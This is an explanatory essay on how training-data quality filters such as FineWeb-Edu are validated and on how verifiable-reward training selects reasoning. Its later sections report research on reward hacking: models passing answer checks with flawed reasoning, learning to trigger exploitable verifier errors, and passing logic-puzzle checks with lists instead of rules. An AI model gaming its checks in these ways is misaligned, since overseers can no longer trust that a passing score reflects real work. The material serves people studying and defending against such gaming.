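The gap of 0.77 isn't an estimate for the whole corpus, because the sample consists of pages where rewriting had changed the classifier's score most. The sample was also balanced across the language model's scores, which gives extra weight to high-scoring pages because most web pages score low. Some of those high scores will be due to chance, and a second rater would tend to score those pages lower even if neither rater were biased overall.

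How much a gap like this matters depends on how people use the scores. If a model rated every page 0.77 points too high, keeping the top 10% would still select the same pages, but keeping everything above 3 would select too many. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, found a similar gap between models. They asked trained people to rate 511 pages with FineWeb-Edu's instructions, three people to a page, and concluded that strong language models rank pages reliably. Classifiers trained on the scores of three such models ranked pages in much the same order, with correlations above 0.87, but those trained on Gemma's scores gave the highest numbers, followed by those trained on Mistral's and then Llama's. Ali and colleagues say that fixed thresholds such as 3 "lack general validity" without extensive testing.

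### "Educational" as a name for what works

Someone who builds these filters could object that they are meant to produce better models, and that "educational" is only a convenient name for the pages that do so.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence for this reply in *DataComp-LM*, which introduced DCLM. They compared several filters with human judgements of page quality. The closest match was a filter that asks a language model whether a page is suitable for training. Given one page that people rated good and one they rated bad, it would rank the good one higher about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for simple classifiers based on words and word pairs. Yet the filter that agreed best with people led to a worse model than the best simple classifier did. The two models scored 28.6 and 30.2 respectively on an average of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

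The reply is sufficient when the new use is close to the one tested. A team training a small English model to do well on MMLU and ARC has direct evidence that FineWeb-Edu helps, and doesn't need to know whether its pages would suit a classroom. The reply is also sufficient when a team treats the scores as a suggestion and tests the resulting model on its own task. It fails when people rely on the meaning of "educational", or when what works for one purpose doesn't work for another.

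### Rankings that change with the test

In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and from DCLM. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles instruction-following examples and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

| Score | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 37.5 | 35.5 |
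| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.1 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 76.2 | 76.9 |

FineWeb-Edu did better than DCLM on the three tests closest to schoolwork and worse on the other three, so Ben Allal and colleagues mixed the two corpora. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) reports a similar split for Chinese text. FineWeb-Edu's method scored higher than DCLM's on the average of the Chinese tests (0.329 to 0.305) but lower on HellaSwag (0.295 to 0.310).

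The same thing happens within a single corpus. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report*, trained small models on slices of FineWeb-Edu with different educational scores. Higher-scoring slices sometimes gave worse results on HellaSwag and PIQA, so selecting pages with higher scores can hurt performance on those tests.

Even the MMLU result differs between studies. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on DCLM gave a score of 53.4% on MMLU, against 42.9% for FineWeb-Edu. Differences in testing software may explain part of the disagreement with Ben Allal and colleagues. When Li and colleagues compared a model trained on each corpus, the two scored similarly on MMLU under LightEval, the program Ben Allal and colleagues used, but the DCLM model was ahead by close to 10 points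 under another program.

Fang and colleagues also let an already trained model look up pages in the corpora while it answered questions. FineWeb-Edu was slightly better for this use, with 75.2% on MMLU against 74.5%. The training result would therefore not have been a good reason to reject FineWeb-Edu as a reference library.

### New subjects

Penedo and colleagues found that educational filtering also increased the share of a corpus's pages on education, history and politics, and reduced the share on business, law, entertainment and travel. To measure the effect on models, they used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

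| Perplexity of the trained model | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on fields of mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

The filter probably removed pages that would be useful for a model meant to discuss films or understand informal speech. The benchmarks used to justify the filter hardly tested those abilities, so the pages' low scores were not evidence that they were useless.

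Ben Allal and colleagues were more careful with mathematics and code, keeping the method but writing new scoring prompts, training new classifiers and testing the results again. For code, they trained a separate classifier for each of 15 languages. Filtering raised the score on Python problems from 20.7 to 25.6, and on C++ problems from 16.7 to 24.8. A threshold of 3 worked well for most languages, but Java did better with 2. The tests didn't cover Markdown, a language for formatting documents, so the team set its threshold at 3 after looking at examples. No downstream result supports that choice, but this isn't visible in the finished dataset.

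### New languages

Evidence on using filters across languages is more favourable. Ali and colleagues trained their classifiers on pages in 35 European languages and set thresholds by rank instead of by a fixed score. Compared with existing hand-written rules, their stricter filter kept 16% less text but improved the final benchmark results by 7.2% on average across 13 languages. The same classifiers also improved results in three languages they hadn't been trained on: Arabic, Thai and Chinese.

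Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to select French pages. A language model trained on those pages had higher average accuracy than one trained on pages chosen by a French classifier.

Usefulness can evidently carry over a long way, but Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether the classifiers recognise good content or just formatting that good examples share across languages, such as Wikipedia markup. Accuracy also fell on some tests even though the average rose. Their multilingual filter raised average accuracy in Chinese from 40.2% to 42.4%, but lowered it from 36.2% to 34.6% on AGIEval, a test drawn from real exams. A single drop like this could be chance, but a team building an exam tutor would want to check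 it.

The scores are harder to carry over than the method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) had Llama 3.3 score German pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt and kept those that scored at least 3. *From Data to Device* also used scores from 0 to 5 for German pages, but the model was from Mistral. Ali and colleagues found that Mistral models tend to score higher than Llama models, so a page with a 3 from the Mistral model might get only a 2 from Llama. Anyone who stores such scores should at least record which model and prompt produced them.

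### Audits and claims about what a corpus contains

In an audit, the label has to be true. Suppose a company tells a school board that its model learned mainly from educational text, or a researcher uses the scores to estimate how much of the web is educational. A better MMLU result supports neither claim. People would have to judge a random sample of pages, as in the social science studies. If reviewers rejected 40 of 200 random pages from the filtered corpus, about 20% of its pages would be mislabelled, give or take 5.5 percentage points.

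An auditor should also read the prompt. None of the five conditions in FineWeb-Edu's prompt explicitly requires a page to be accurate. A clear, well-organised page full of errors could therefore score well even if the model followed the instructions.

Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, ran into this problem when looking for text for actual teaching. They argue that a single educational score is too broad, since a page can be engaging but wrong, or accurate but too difficult for young readers. They had GPT-4.1 mini compare pairs of pages from a version of FineWeb-Edu on six separate criteria, including factual accuracy and suitability for primary schools. They then trained scorers on its choices and applied them to 322 million documents.

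Separate criteria make it easier to choose the right label for a new use, but each label still needs its own evidence. The best of these scorers agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on about 92% of new comparisons, but this again measures agreement with a language model. Models trained on the newly filtered text also had higher average accuracy across nine benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, though there was only one run of each and the gains were concentrated in particular tests. That is a reason to try the new filter for training, but a teacher who wants to know whether a page scored high for accuracy contains errors would still need someone to check the facts.

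## When answers check the reasoning, and models learn to pass the check

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This reasoning is an annotation, and it is easier to check by the final answer than directly, because a program can compare the answer with a key, while judging the reasoning takes someone who understands the problem. Developers use this check on a huge scale to select reasoning and to train models on it. Selection keeps whatever reasoning passes, and training makes the model produce more like it, so a weakness in the check matters more than it would in a single test.

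### Keeping reasoning that reaches the right answer

The practice goes back to *STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, whose title is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". A model worked through questions with known answers, and a program kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the model saw the right one and tried to write reasoning that led to it. The researchers trained the model on all the reasoning the program kept, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. They warned that questions that are easy to guess correctly, such as yes-or-no questions, would let through a lot of poor reasoning.

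The successor to this method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training used in the random-rewards experiments. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reward normally depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this an outcome reward and notes that it doesn't show which step caused a success or failure.

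Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It reasons validly on 40 and gets them all right. It guesses on the other 60 and gets 15 right, so 15 of its 55 right answers (27%) rest on invalid reasoning. A right answer raises the probability that the reasoning was valid from 0.40 to 0.73, but a program that keeps every right answer also keeps the 15 with invalid reasoning.

| Options per question | Right answers | Right answers with invalid reasoning |
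|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 43% |
| 4 | 55% | 27% |
| 10 | 46% | 13% |

Real models don't always guess blindly. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability of a right answer after flawed reasoning as

(1 − λ) s + λ / n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model prefers the right option anyway, perhaps because the others are obviously wrong. With four options, λ = 0.5 and s = 0.65, the probability is 0.45 instead of 0.25. The model in the example would then score 67%, with 40% of its right answers resting on invalid reasoning.

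More plausible wrong options reduce this problem. Guo and colleagues trained models on two-option questions, where a blind guess succeeds half the time, and tested them on ten-option ones. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% when trained with the wrong option it was most likely to choose, and 39.9% with the one it was least likely to choose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 53.2% and 49.4%.

A model can earn an outcome reward without reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to pick the better of two research ideas through rewards for the right choice and format. Late in training, its output shrank to nine tokens with no reasoning, and its rewards recovered to about their earlier level.

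### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

Answers to open-ended questions are much harder to guess, but a right answer can still rest on bad reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read models' solutions to competition problems step by step, looking for missing steps, faulty logic, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts. The readers could ignore slips that didn't affect the answer. In one solution, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described seven steps, carried out none of the calculations, and gave the right answer, 245.

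On harder problems, a larger share of right answers came with flawed solutions. General models also produced such solutions more often than models specialised in mathematics did, even when the specialised model was far smaller. A right answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on problems the model finds difficult, which are often the problems where people most want to know whether it understood.

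In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using outcome rewards, then classified the flaws in its solutions that reached the right answer. Software proposed the categories, and four annotators reviewed the solutions.

| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
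| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Confused working, then suddenly the right answer | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

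Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A solution that skips the check for zero may need only one more line, while a miracle step gives no reason to believe the answer. The two studies also use different standards. Wang and colleagues let their readers ignore some errors that Mang and colleagues count, so any rate of flawed reasoning depends on the definition of a flaw.

Memory probably explains some of the miracle steps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The model may have seen the answer in training and jumped to it when its reasoning failed. The researchers describe the link between memory and miracle steps only as a correlation.

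Mang and colleagues also tested leading 2025 models on 32 problems. Among correct answers, the share with flawed reasoning was 14% for GPT-5 (4 of 29), 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 48% for o4-mini. These rates don't apply generally, because the researchers had chosen problems that the small model got right only through flawed reasoning. Today's models are also much stronger. But the results show that a model can get 25 to 29 of 32 answers right and still give unsound reasons for many of them.

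### Trying until something passes

As the first section mentioned, repeated attempts give wrong annotations more chances to pass. If a check accepts 5% of wrong candidates, the probability that at least one of n independent wrong ones passes is

1 − 0.95^n

If each independent try has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one is 23% in five tries, 64% in 20 and over 99% in 100. Anyone who sees only the accepted candidate might think the risk was still 5%.

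Mang and colleagues found that the effect can be large. They counted a problem from the 2024 AIME as solved if any of 1,024 attempts gave the right answer. By that measure, the model trained with outcome rewards solved about 58% of the problems, but only 26.7% when the reasoning also had to be sound, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For more than half of the problems it appeared to solve, none of the 1,024 attempts reached the right answer through sound reasoning.

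A team can reduce the risk by choosing a candidate with one set of tests, then testing it once on fresh data that played no part in the choice. If the second test also accepts 5% of wrong candidates, independently of the first, the chance of accepting a wrong one falls from 64% to about 3%. But if the team revises a candidate that fails and tests it again on the same data, the data are no longer fresh. The second test must also be able to catch mistakes that the first one misses, and new problems may still miss them if the same faulty program marks the answers.

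Limiting the number of tries helps because objects the model can label correctly tend to pass early, while those it can't tend to need many tries to pass. Suppose that for half the objects each try has a 70% chance of being right, and for the other half the model is never right. The check accepts 95% of right annotations and 5% of wrong ones. With a limit of two tries per object, 88% of the accepted annotations are right, compared with only 60% with a limit of 20. However, the lower limit leaves about 12% of the easier objects without a right annotation, instead of 2%.

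If a team needs all 20 tries, it can instead keep the total risk at 5% by using a stricter check that accepts only about 0.26% of wrong candidates. Either way, the team has to record how many candidates it tried, including those it threw away.

### Why random errors mostly slow training

In selection, a single false acceptance can decide the outcome. Training averages over many thousands of rewards, so it can tolerate much worse checks if their errors are random. What matters then is J, which is 1 minus the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates and, as explained earlier, sets the speed and direction of learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this for GRPO, the algorithm from the random-rewards experiments. If p is the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong, p changes at the rate

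−η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ measures the spread of the rewards. Everything in this expression except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J alone determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. A model that never gets a question right (p = 1) stays there, because training has no right answer to reinforce.

This is why a check can be poor evidence about one annotation and still be useful for training. The lenient check from the first section, for example, has a small but positive J of 0.15, and small advantages add up over a long training run.

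Experiments on writing Python programs showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0. However, Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, final scores were 14.6% to 16.0%, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. The 14.6% score came from a check whose errors were mostly false acceptances. When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning can produce a worse model.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment described earlier, in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by only about four points.

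Lv and colleagues suspected that many wrong answers still contained useful reasoning, so they tested this by rewarding phrases typical of careful reasoning and ignoring the answers. The score reached 70.2%, then declined as the solutions became too long to finish. Like some researchers who studied random rewards, they conclude that training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. A related Qwen model had partly memorised MATH-500, so the tolerance may be lower on tests a model hasn't seen.

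Other results are less reassuring. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted. With 50% corrupted, however, Qwen models did worse on graph problems, and Llama models did worse on mathematics and science. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the study mentioned earlier that put a model's own typical mistakes in the answer key, found no safe level of error. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to the type of error, since Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random.

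Lv and colleagues argue that reversing rewards for individual answers, rather than whole questions, hardly affects the final result. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study of program-writing in which reversing the rewards for just 10% of answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Differences in the task and the algorithm may explain the conflict.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

An exploitable error is a false acceptance that a model can learn to trigger. Suppose a check accepts only 2% of a model's wrong answers, but accepts every one that has a certain feature. If it also accepts every right answer, J starts at 0.98. But a wrong answer with that feature gets the same reward as a right one and may be easier to produce. As the model learns to produce more of these answers, the false-acceptance rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero.

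In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums with decimals. Without the added errors, training raised their two models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

| Error planted in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random acceptances and rejections | Slower rise, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
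| Accepts answers that are close to right | Stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts any answer with a feature that goes with sound working | Stalls |
| Accepts any answer with a feature that goes with bad working | Collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for the stalled run in the fourth row and 0.6% for the collapsed run in the fifth, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. False rejections did much less harm, even when they were extremely common. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at the sums.

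The starting error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse, probably because the one-sided errors pushed the model towards consistently high or low estimates.

Two other factors predicted more. One is how often the model's answers have the rewarded feature before training. The other is whether answers with that feature are right more or less often than the model's other answers. A common feature that goes with wrong answers tends to cause a collapse, because training reinforces the bad reasoning behind those answers too. A common feature that goes with right answers tends to cause a stall. A rare feature that goes with wrong answers usually fades away.

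In the run that accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so the training score alone would have looked excellent. But from then on, right and wrong answers passed about equally often. The check had been informative at the start, but a pass was no longer evidence that an answer was right.

Real checkers make both kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi find that programs that match answers against a key err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language models used as judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, one program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a J of 0.50. Training could succeed with either value if the errors were random, but five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed with one language-model judge.

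Not every false acceptance is exploitable. In one study, incomplete tests for computer programs inflated the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. False acceptances also didn't increase over 800 steps of training.

Measuring a checker's errors only once, before training, may therefore be misleading. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. They recommend measuring the checker's error rates on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score beside the training reward. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

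### Lists of labels instead of rules

The clearest case outside planted errors comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models details of trains, such as the colours of their cars, and labelled each train eastbound or westbound. The models had to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". This rule is the annotation. The check applied it to the same trains and compared the results with the labels.

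Some models listed which trains were eastbound instead of finding a rule. A list gives the right label for every train in the puzzle, so it passes the check, but it can't label a new train.

To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and left their colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. (Bujana and Karsilayan used a similar idea when they disguised their netlists.) This test needs no expert labels and no access to the model's reasoning. There were 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty, and the smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5 Nano, had these results:

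| Difficulty (250 puzzles each) | Found a rule | Passed with a list | Share of passes that were lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | 74% | 15% | 17% |
| Medium | 12% | 59% | 83% |
| Hard | 3% | 74% | 96% |

The model and the check were the same throughout, but a pass on a basic puzzle was excellent evidence that the model had found a rule, while a pass on a hard one was nearly always a false acceptance. An average over all the puzzles would hide this difference. The check's error rate on easy cases also can't be assumed to hold for difficult ones.

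More computation sometimes led a model to pass the check more often with a list instead of a real rule. GPT-5 Mini did this on none of the hard puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, 18 at the middle setting and 59 at the highest. It also found real rules more often, raising its accuracy on these puzzles from 8% to 44%.

Helff and colleagues blame training with verifiable rewards. None of the models they class as trained without it, which include GPT-4o and three Ministral models, produced such lists. But two OLMo-3 models trained with it didn't either, and full-size GPT-5 did so on only four of the 1,000 puzzles. The researchers also had to assume which training method OpenAI had used for its models. Comparing these models can't establish that such training causes the problem, and the OLMo-3 results show that it doesn't always do so.

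Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the check that uses renamed trains. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the reward.

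### Checking each step

A right answer can come from bad reasoning, so the most direct remedy is to check the reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a reward for intermediate steps a process reward, and describes it as more informative than an outcome reward but harder to collect and easier to game if badly specified. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an early example, released a large set of step-by-step labels for mathematics and used them to improve models' reasoning. About 20% of those labels are wrong, according to work that Gupta and Joshi cite.

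Mang and colleagues offer a cheaper version. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric listing what a sound solution must justify. A small model then uses the rubric to give each solution a score from 0 to 10, and that score replaces the outcome reward. They trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one with each kind of reward:

| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a sound solution in 1,024 tries | 26.7% | 62.6% |
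| Right answers with miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Right answers with neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Right answers with unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Right answers with errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more steps that can go wrong. This seems better overall, since a reader can correct a slip in a complete argument more easily than supply a missing argument.

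The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the small model, and judged whether the final solutions were sound. A model trained to meet Gemini's criteria for good reasoning has an advantage when Gemini is the judge. Mang and colleagues largely addressed this concern by comparing Gemini's judgments with experts', finding an F1 of 0.90 and no preference for the rubric-trained model. They didn't test how much of the improvement came from the rubrics and how much from having a strong model provide the scores.

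The rubric scorer also makes mistakes. It detected flawed solutions with an F1 of 0.69, compared with about 0.38 for an existing step-by-step scorer. But 17.6% of the correct answers it gave full marks still rested on flawed reasoning. The method also needs a model that can solve the problems, and Mang and colleagues dropped the problems that Gemini answered incorrectly.

Rubrics are used mainly because they require fewer model calls. With about ten solutions per problem and 20 steps in each, scoring every step with Gemini would take around 200 calls per problem, while the rubric takes one. Proof checkers can verify every step exactly and with little compute, but only after someone has translated the problem into a formal language, and a vacuous specification can still go unnoticed there.

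Rewarding part of the reasoning can help in other tasks too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested models on questions surrounded by distracting text. Adding a reward for identifying the useful source worked better than the outcome reward alone for every model and every kind of distraction tested.

However, a model can also learn to trigger a step checker's errors. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes three kinds of this behaviour, and one of its training runs collapsed at step 365 even though it combined step scores with checked answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward a model had gained from a step checker vanished when the researchers reworded its solutions, which suggests that much of the gain came from style. *Cliff* (2026) has a judge find the first mistake in a solution, and uses a mathematical condition to ensure that right answers outrank wrong ones. But whether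 the steps before the mistake get credit still depends on the judge's verdict.

Step checking may therefore work best in a limited role. Gupta and Joshi report that using a step checker's scores as the main reward cut one small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. Using a step checker only when every attempt at a problem had failed avoided this drop.

### Using a trusted check during training

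Another option is to keep the existing check and add some trusted labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives a way to correct training by auditing some of the model's answers. In simple simulated choice problems, the correction reduced exploitation of the check and increased the share of right answers. This applies the second view to training, much as social scientists use a small sample labeled by experts to correct a measured share.

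Egashira and colleagues switched between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a stall. Preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two, which would be expensive if the trusted check were a human expert. In most cases the model also kept triggering the planted error, which it had learned to combine with correct working. Its answers improved, but the faulty checker still accepted almost everything, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.
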